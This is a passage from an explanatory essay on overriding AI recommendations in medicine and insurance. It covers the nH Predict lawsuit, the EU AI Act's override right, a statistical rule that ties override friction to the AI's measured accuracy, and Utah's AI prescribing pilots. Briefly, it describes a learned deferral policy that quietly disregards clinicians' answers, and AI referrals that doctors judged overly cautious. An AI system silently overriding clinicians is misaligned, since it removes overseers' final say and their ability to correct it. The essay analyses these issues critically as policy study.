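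For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. STAT described the 1% as an overall target, so a case manager could keep one patient longer, but only by sending others home earlier than predicted. Like the rankings of clinicians in Nairobi, such a target deters both overrides that would correct a mistake and overrides that would introduce one.

A NaviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the nH Predict program is not used to make coverage decisions and that its predictions are "estimates only".

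Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company deliberately limited employees' discretion and disciplined and fired those who deviated from nH Predict's predictions, even when patients needed more care. No court has found that this happened. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff concerned, but left the question of whether nH Predict determined coverage for later. The case was still pending in late September, when Potter (2026) reviewed its progress in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

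Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also explains the origin of the widely repeated claim that the program has a 90% error rate. The complaint says that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if the other 99,800 denials were all right, to almost 100%, if they were all wrong.

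### A right to override and protection for using it

The European Union's AI Act pushes in the other direction. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

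Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, and puts the burden on the AI. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU planned to start them in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Such systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

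Some American states instead reserve certain decisions for clinicians. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care for a California health insurer on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review denials on those grounds personally, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, though therapists may use it for administrative work.

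Article 14 provides a right to override the AI, but leaves it to other law to protect people from being penalised by an employer or court merely for disagreeing with it. An employer could give staff a working override button and still rank them by how seldom they press it. The state rules settle who must decide, but they do not by themselves protect a physician who departs from the software's recommendation. A physician worried about a performance review could satisfy a signature requirement by approving everything the software suggests. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is stricter, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a physician who agreed with the software had not thought about the case.

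A hospital can promise not to discipline a nurse for an honest override, and can pay for the nurse's legal defence, but it cannot stop an injured patient from suing. A legislature could limit such lawsuits, but if it protected every override, a nurse who dismissed sepsis alerts without reading them would have the same protection as Hart, who had examined the patient and found a specific reason to refuse.

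UC Davis's stated policy avoids that problem by disciplining nurses only for overrides that clearly violate standards of care. This keeps some burden on the nurse without punishing every reasonable decision that turns out badly. But to make nurses less afraid of overriding, the hospital has to make sure they know the policy and see managers follow it when an override goes wrong.

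## Rules that tie the cost of overriding to measured accuracy

A nurse who trusts the hospital not to punish an honest override may still have to phone a doctor before making one. Whether the call is worthwhile depends on how often such overrides are mistakes, which a hospital can measure. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend an antibiotic for each infection, and wants a rule that makes the system's recommendations harder or easier to override as evidence comes in.

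### Measuring who is right

The rule needs a defined class of cases, such as urinary infections in adults on general wards. The hospital should define the class before it looks at any results, because anyone who can change the definition afterwards can usually find a class in which the AI did well.

The hospital then takes a random sample of disagreements, meaning cases in which a doctor has seen the AI's recommendation and still wants a different drug. In the earlier probability example, the person and the AI each answered alone, and the AI was right in 69% of their disagreements. But the selective group accepted the AI's answer in most of those cases. In every 1,000 cases, they made 60 corrective overrides and 45 detrimental ones, so the AI was right in only 43% of the cases they still disputed. A form that deterred the same share of both kinds of override would have increased their errors.

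Reviewers judge each sampled case without knowing which drug the AI recommended. Before they start, a clerk asks the doctor for any fact missing from the patient's file, such as a reaction the patient described that morning, and adds it. Otherwise an override based on something only the doctor knew would look like a mistake. If both drugs were wrong, the override made no difference and the hospital can leave the case out. If the reviewers can't decide, the case should count against the AI, because the AI's accuracy has to justify the extra work of overriding it.

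Suppose the AI was right in 138 of 200 disagreements, or 69%. Another 200 cases would give a slightly different figure, so the hospital needs a range. For a share p in a sample of n cases, the lower end of a standard 95% interval is

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here the interval runs from about 62% to 75%. The rule should use the 62%, so that a small sample counts against friction.

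The formula treats the 200 disagreements as independent. If ten doctors supplied 20 each, and each doctor tended to repeat the same good or bad calls, the sample would contain less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same doctor, the 200 cases would provide about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the lower bound would drop to 57%.

### Choosing how much friction

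Of the 200 overrides, 138 were detrimental and 62 corrective, so forbidding them all would have prevented a net 76 errors. If friction always deterred both kinds in equal proportion, and the hospital cared only about the number of errors, it should forbid overriding whenever the AI is right in more than half of disagreements. Intermediate levels of friction make sense because they can deter a larger share of detrimental overrides than of corrective ones. A form that stopped 90 of the detrimental overrides and 15 of the corrective ones would prevent a net 75 errors, almost as many as the ban, while still allowing 47 corrections.

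The harms also differ. If blocking a correction does twice as much damage as letting a bad override through, unselective friction helps only when the AI is right in more than 67% of disagreements. The estimate of 69% passes that test, but the lower bound does not. A hospital that counted both harms equally might use a scale like this one, whose cut-offs are a matter of policy:

| Lower bound of the AI's share of disagreements | What an override takes |
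|---|---|
| Below 50% | Nothing |
| 50–60% | One click |
| 60–75% | A written reason that someone reads |
| 75–90% | A colleague's approval |
| Above 90% | A hard stop, with an exception for emergencies |

On this scale, a result of 138 out of 200 supports requiring a written reason for an override, but not a phone call for approval. If the upper end of the interval fell below 50%, the burden of proof should move to the AI. The hospital could, for example, hide the AI's recommendation until a pharmacist endorsed it.

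Suppose 20 of the 200 patients had kidney disease, and the AI was right in 14 of those cases. That is 70%, slightly better than the overall figure, but the interval runs from 48% to 85%, so these cases alone don't justify any friction. At a rate of 69%, the hospital would need about 27 cases to lift the lower bound above 50%, and about 114 to lift it above 60%. Until then, it could apply the whole class's rule to kidney patients if nothing suggests that they differ. If the AI had been right in only eight of the 20 cases, compared with 130 of the other 180, the hospital should exempt kidney patients from the rule at once.

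The AI's overall accuracy can't replace this measurement. In the earlier example, the software was right on 90% of prescriptions at both hospitals, but requiring a written reason raised errors at one and lowered them at the other. An accuracy test on 200 random prescriptions would also include only about 20 overrides, too few for a precise estimate.

### Stepping back down

Friction should expire on a set date, perhaps after six months, unless a new sample supports it. It should end sooner if, for example, the model is updated or the patients it serves change. The hospital could also review 50 new disagreements every quarter and reduce the friction if the AI was right in 27 or fewer. If the AI's true accuracy in disagreements were still 69%, a result that low would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If it had fallen to 50%, one quarterly check would detect the fall about three times in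 four.

Sampling only the overrides that people complete would mislead the hospital. In the example, 48 detrimental and 47 corrective overrides remain after the selective form is introduced. The AI is right in 51% of them, with a lower bound well under 50%, so under the rule the hospital would drop the form. But the figure is that low because the form had prevented bad overrides, which would return without it.

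The software can avoid most of this problem by recording that a doctor wants to override before it shows the form. But doctors who expect a form may stop questioning the recommendation at all. To detect that, the hospital can choose a random share of cases, say 5%, and tell doctors on screen from the start that overriding takes one click. If doctors dispute the AI much more often in those cases, the form is suppressing disagreement that the log doesn't capture. In the example, every 200 one-click overrides lead to 75 errors that the form would have prevented, so a hospital could reasonably leave out cases where a bad override might kill someone.

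Studies of simulated clinicians can't replace studies of real ones. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 23%, but the psychologists were simulated. The program turns an override into an acceptance when the simulated psychologist's inclination to override falls below a set level, so the result partly follows from the program's design.

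### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried to move authority from doctors to AI in stages. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process requests to renew prescriptions. In October, the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne. The table compares the renewal stages in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) with the acne stages described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

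| | Renewals | New acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | Weekly |
| Drugs | About 190 | A short list of skin treatments |

In the first stage, the AI's answer has no effect until a doctor adopts it. After that stage, the AI's prescription stands unless someone objects, so the burden of proof moves to the doctor.

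The move depends partly on the number of patients. The renewal agreement lists how often doctors and the AI agree as a benchmark, but sets no minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) told the state's medical licensing board that the AI must demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase. Officials therefore decide what counts as passing. They can also modify or cancel the pilot, but a trigger fixed in advance would be harder to dispute.

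Even if doctors found no errors in 100 first-stage prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 250 prescriptions, it could be as high as 1.2%. Later reviews might also miss rare problems. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 5% sample would contain no errors in about 60% of months.

The definition of the class also matters. The agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole system, whereas Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 requests for each group of medicines. Because the agreement's drug list runs from vitamin D to blood thinners such as apixaban, a single count could let the AI pass the first stage after doctors had checked only a handful of renewals for blood thinners.

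### Agreement with doctors and correctness

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. A second doctor then reviewed the queried cases. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate.

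Seeking a second opinion only on the queried renewals can raise the figure but cannot lower it. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has publicly described its results as 97% agreement with human doctors. If a renewal had counted as appropriate only when two doctors approved it, the figure could not have exceeded 91%.

These results also give a rough idea of who was right in disagreements. The second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them (six of the nine percentage points in dispute). At these rates, 250 requests would produce about 16 disputed renewals, and the second doctor would side with the AI in about 11. The interval for the AI's share would run from 44% to 86%, so the first stage would be too small to justify any friction on the scale above.

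Agreement is also a doubtful measure of correctness in this pilot. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI had recommended it. Even without shared evidence, if doctors are right 95% of the time on yes-or-no cases, an AI that agrees with them 91% of the time could be right anywhere from 86% to 96% of the time.

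The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides make a better comparison, reporting that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other. That suggests the AI behaves like another doctor, but two doctors can make the same mistake. To test whether the AI is correct, the state would need to know what happened to patients, for example whether a renewed drug caused side effects that a visit would have caught.

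About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. The state planned to measure most benefits in later phases, and has since started an independent evaluation. For the acne pilot, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for outside auditors from the start. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

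Doctors thought 31% of the renewal AI's referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That may help patients, but doctors would not have checked the tuned system's renewals. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns that companies may be able to change a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at first. If a change makes the AI approve more cases, at least the additional cases should go back to advance review.

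### Where to aim the friction

A hospital could use the AI's confidence in each case to set how hard it is to override. This is the most precise method when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the earlier experiments suggest that it does so only sometimes. The method also fails when the decisive fact is missing from the record.

The stakes are easier to judge in advance. A patient can stop using an acne cream that causes a rash, and a 30-day renewal soon runs out, but nobody can undo a major bleed. Irreversible steps should be harder to take, whether a human or an AI proposes them, and pausing for a second look should be easier. Utah's renewal pilot follows this principle by letting patients ask for a doctor at any point and pharmacists send any renewal to one. The hospital can't determine who is right from the stakes alone, so it still needs the record of disagreements.

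Friction could also depend on each person's record, since people differ so much, as the bail judges did, but most people make too few overrides to measure their accuracy reliably. Suppose a hospital imposes a form on any doctor if, after 20 reviewed overrides, the lower confidence bound on the share that were detrimental exceeds 50%. A doctor would need at least 15 detrimental overrides to meet that threshold. Among 100 doctors whose overrides are right half the time, about two would get the form by chance. A doctor whose overrides are detrimental 69% of the time would have only a 38% chance of getting it.

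A fairer estimate blends the doctor's record with the group's. If 18 of a doctor's 20 overrides were detrimental, and the hospital gave the group average of 69% the same weight as those 20 cases, the estimate would be about 80% instead of 90%. The doctor's own results would count for more as the number of overrides grew.

Software can also adapt its advice to the person instead of imposing a penalty. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes an adviser that learns where an expert tends to err and when that expert accepts contradictory advice. It gives no advice when the likely improvement is not worth the time the expert would spend resolving the disagreement. A less accurate model can therefore be the better adviser if it does well on the cases the expert tends to get wrong. In tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, this approach added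 more value than standard advisers. To build such an adviser, a hospital would need data on each expert's decisions and confidence.

### Learning when to involve a person

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these choices in one learned policy. For each case, the policy decides whether to ask a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It picks the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the expected harm from errors plus a penalty if it asks someone.

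Suppose an AI working alone has a 12% chance of error on a scan. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer has a 9% chance of error, and one who sees only a warning that the case is difficult has a 7% chance. If the radiologist's time counts as three percentage points of error, the radiologist should decide with only the warning, because the total is 10 points, compared with 12 for the AI alone. On a busy night, when the time counts as six points, the total rises to 13 and the AI should decide alone.

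Gao and colleagues' main advance is letting the hospital change the cost of asking, or the weight on each type of error, without retraining the model. They prove that the policy's expected loss comes close to that of the best policy in a chosen comparison group if the past data cover the relevant choices well enough. In three settings, including one that used radiologists' recorded work, the policy did about as well as the alternatives or better. A hospital that has always shown doctors the AI's answer would have no data on what they do without it, so it would first have to withhold the answer in some cases.

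Such a policy can also act as a hidden hard stop. If the system collects a doctor's answer but gives it no weight, the doctor has lost the final say even though no block appears on the screen. The hospital should therefore tell doctors when the system overrides their answer and give them a way to object.

### Objections and safeguards

People will try to game any rule with consequences. A company that wants more authority for its AI can fill the class with easy disputes, and staff who dislike a form can change the inputs until the AI agrees with them. The hospital can keep the company out of the sampling, and its reviewers can look for edited inputs and for orders that doctors cancelled and placed again. Neither measure will catch everything. People have less reason to distort the override figures when fewer rewards and punishments depend on them.

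Different rules for colleagues can also be unfair. A specialist who sees the most unusual cases may override often because the AI is weak on them, and a nurse may resent needing approval for something the next nurse can do alone. Setting how hard it is to override the AI by type of case, rather than by person, avoids most of these problems. Personal records are better used for private feedback, unless the evidence of poor judgement is strong and the person has had a chance to contest it.

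People who rarely decide for themselves may lose the skill to override well. They would then make more harmful overrides, and the rule would add friction, which would give them even less practice. This is plausible because raters in the DeepMind study described earlier became more accurate with practice. A hospital could have doctors answer a random share of cases before they see the AI's recommendation. That keeps them in practice and shows whether their unaided accuracy is falling. If it is, the remedy is training, because more friction would hide the decline.

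Emergencies need a fast route. Doctors could get past the nearly hard stop in Philadelphia with a phone call, but patients still waited days for their drugs. A safer design lets the doctor declare an emergency, place the order at once and explain it within a day, and the warning should describe this option. The hospital should review every use. If half of all overrides go through the emergency route, either people are abusing it or the ordinary route is too slow for those cases.

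Finally, someone has to read the reasons that doctors write. At three minutes each, 200 reasons a week take ten hours, and a hospital that can't spare the time should ask for reasons in fewer cases. Whoever reads them should reply when a doctor reports a fault and look for reasons that recur. If 15 doctors in a month write that the AI ignored a recent kidney test, the hospital should fix the data feed and suspend the form for those patients until the feed is fixed.
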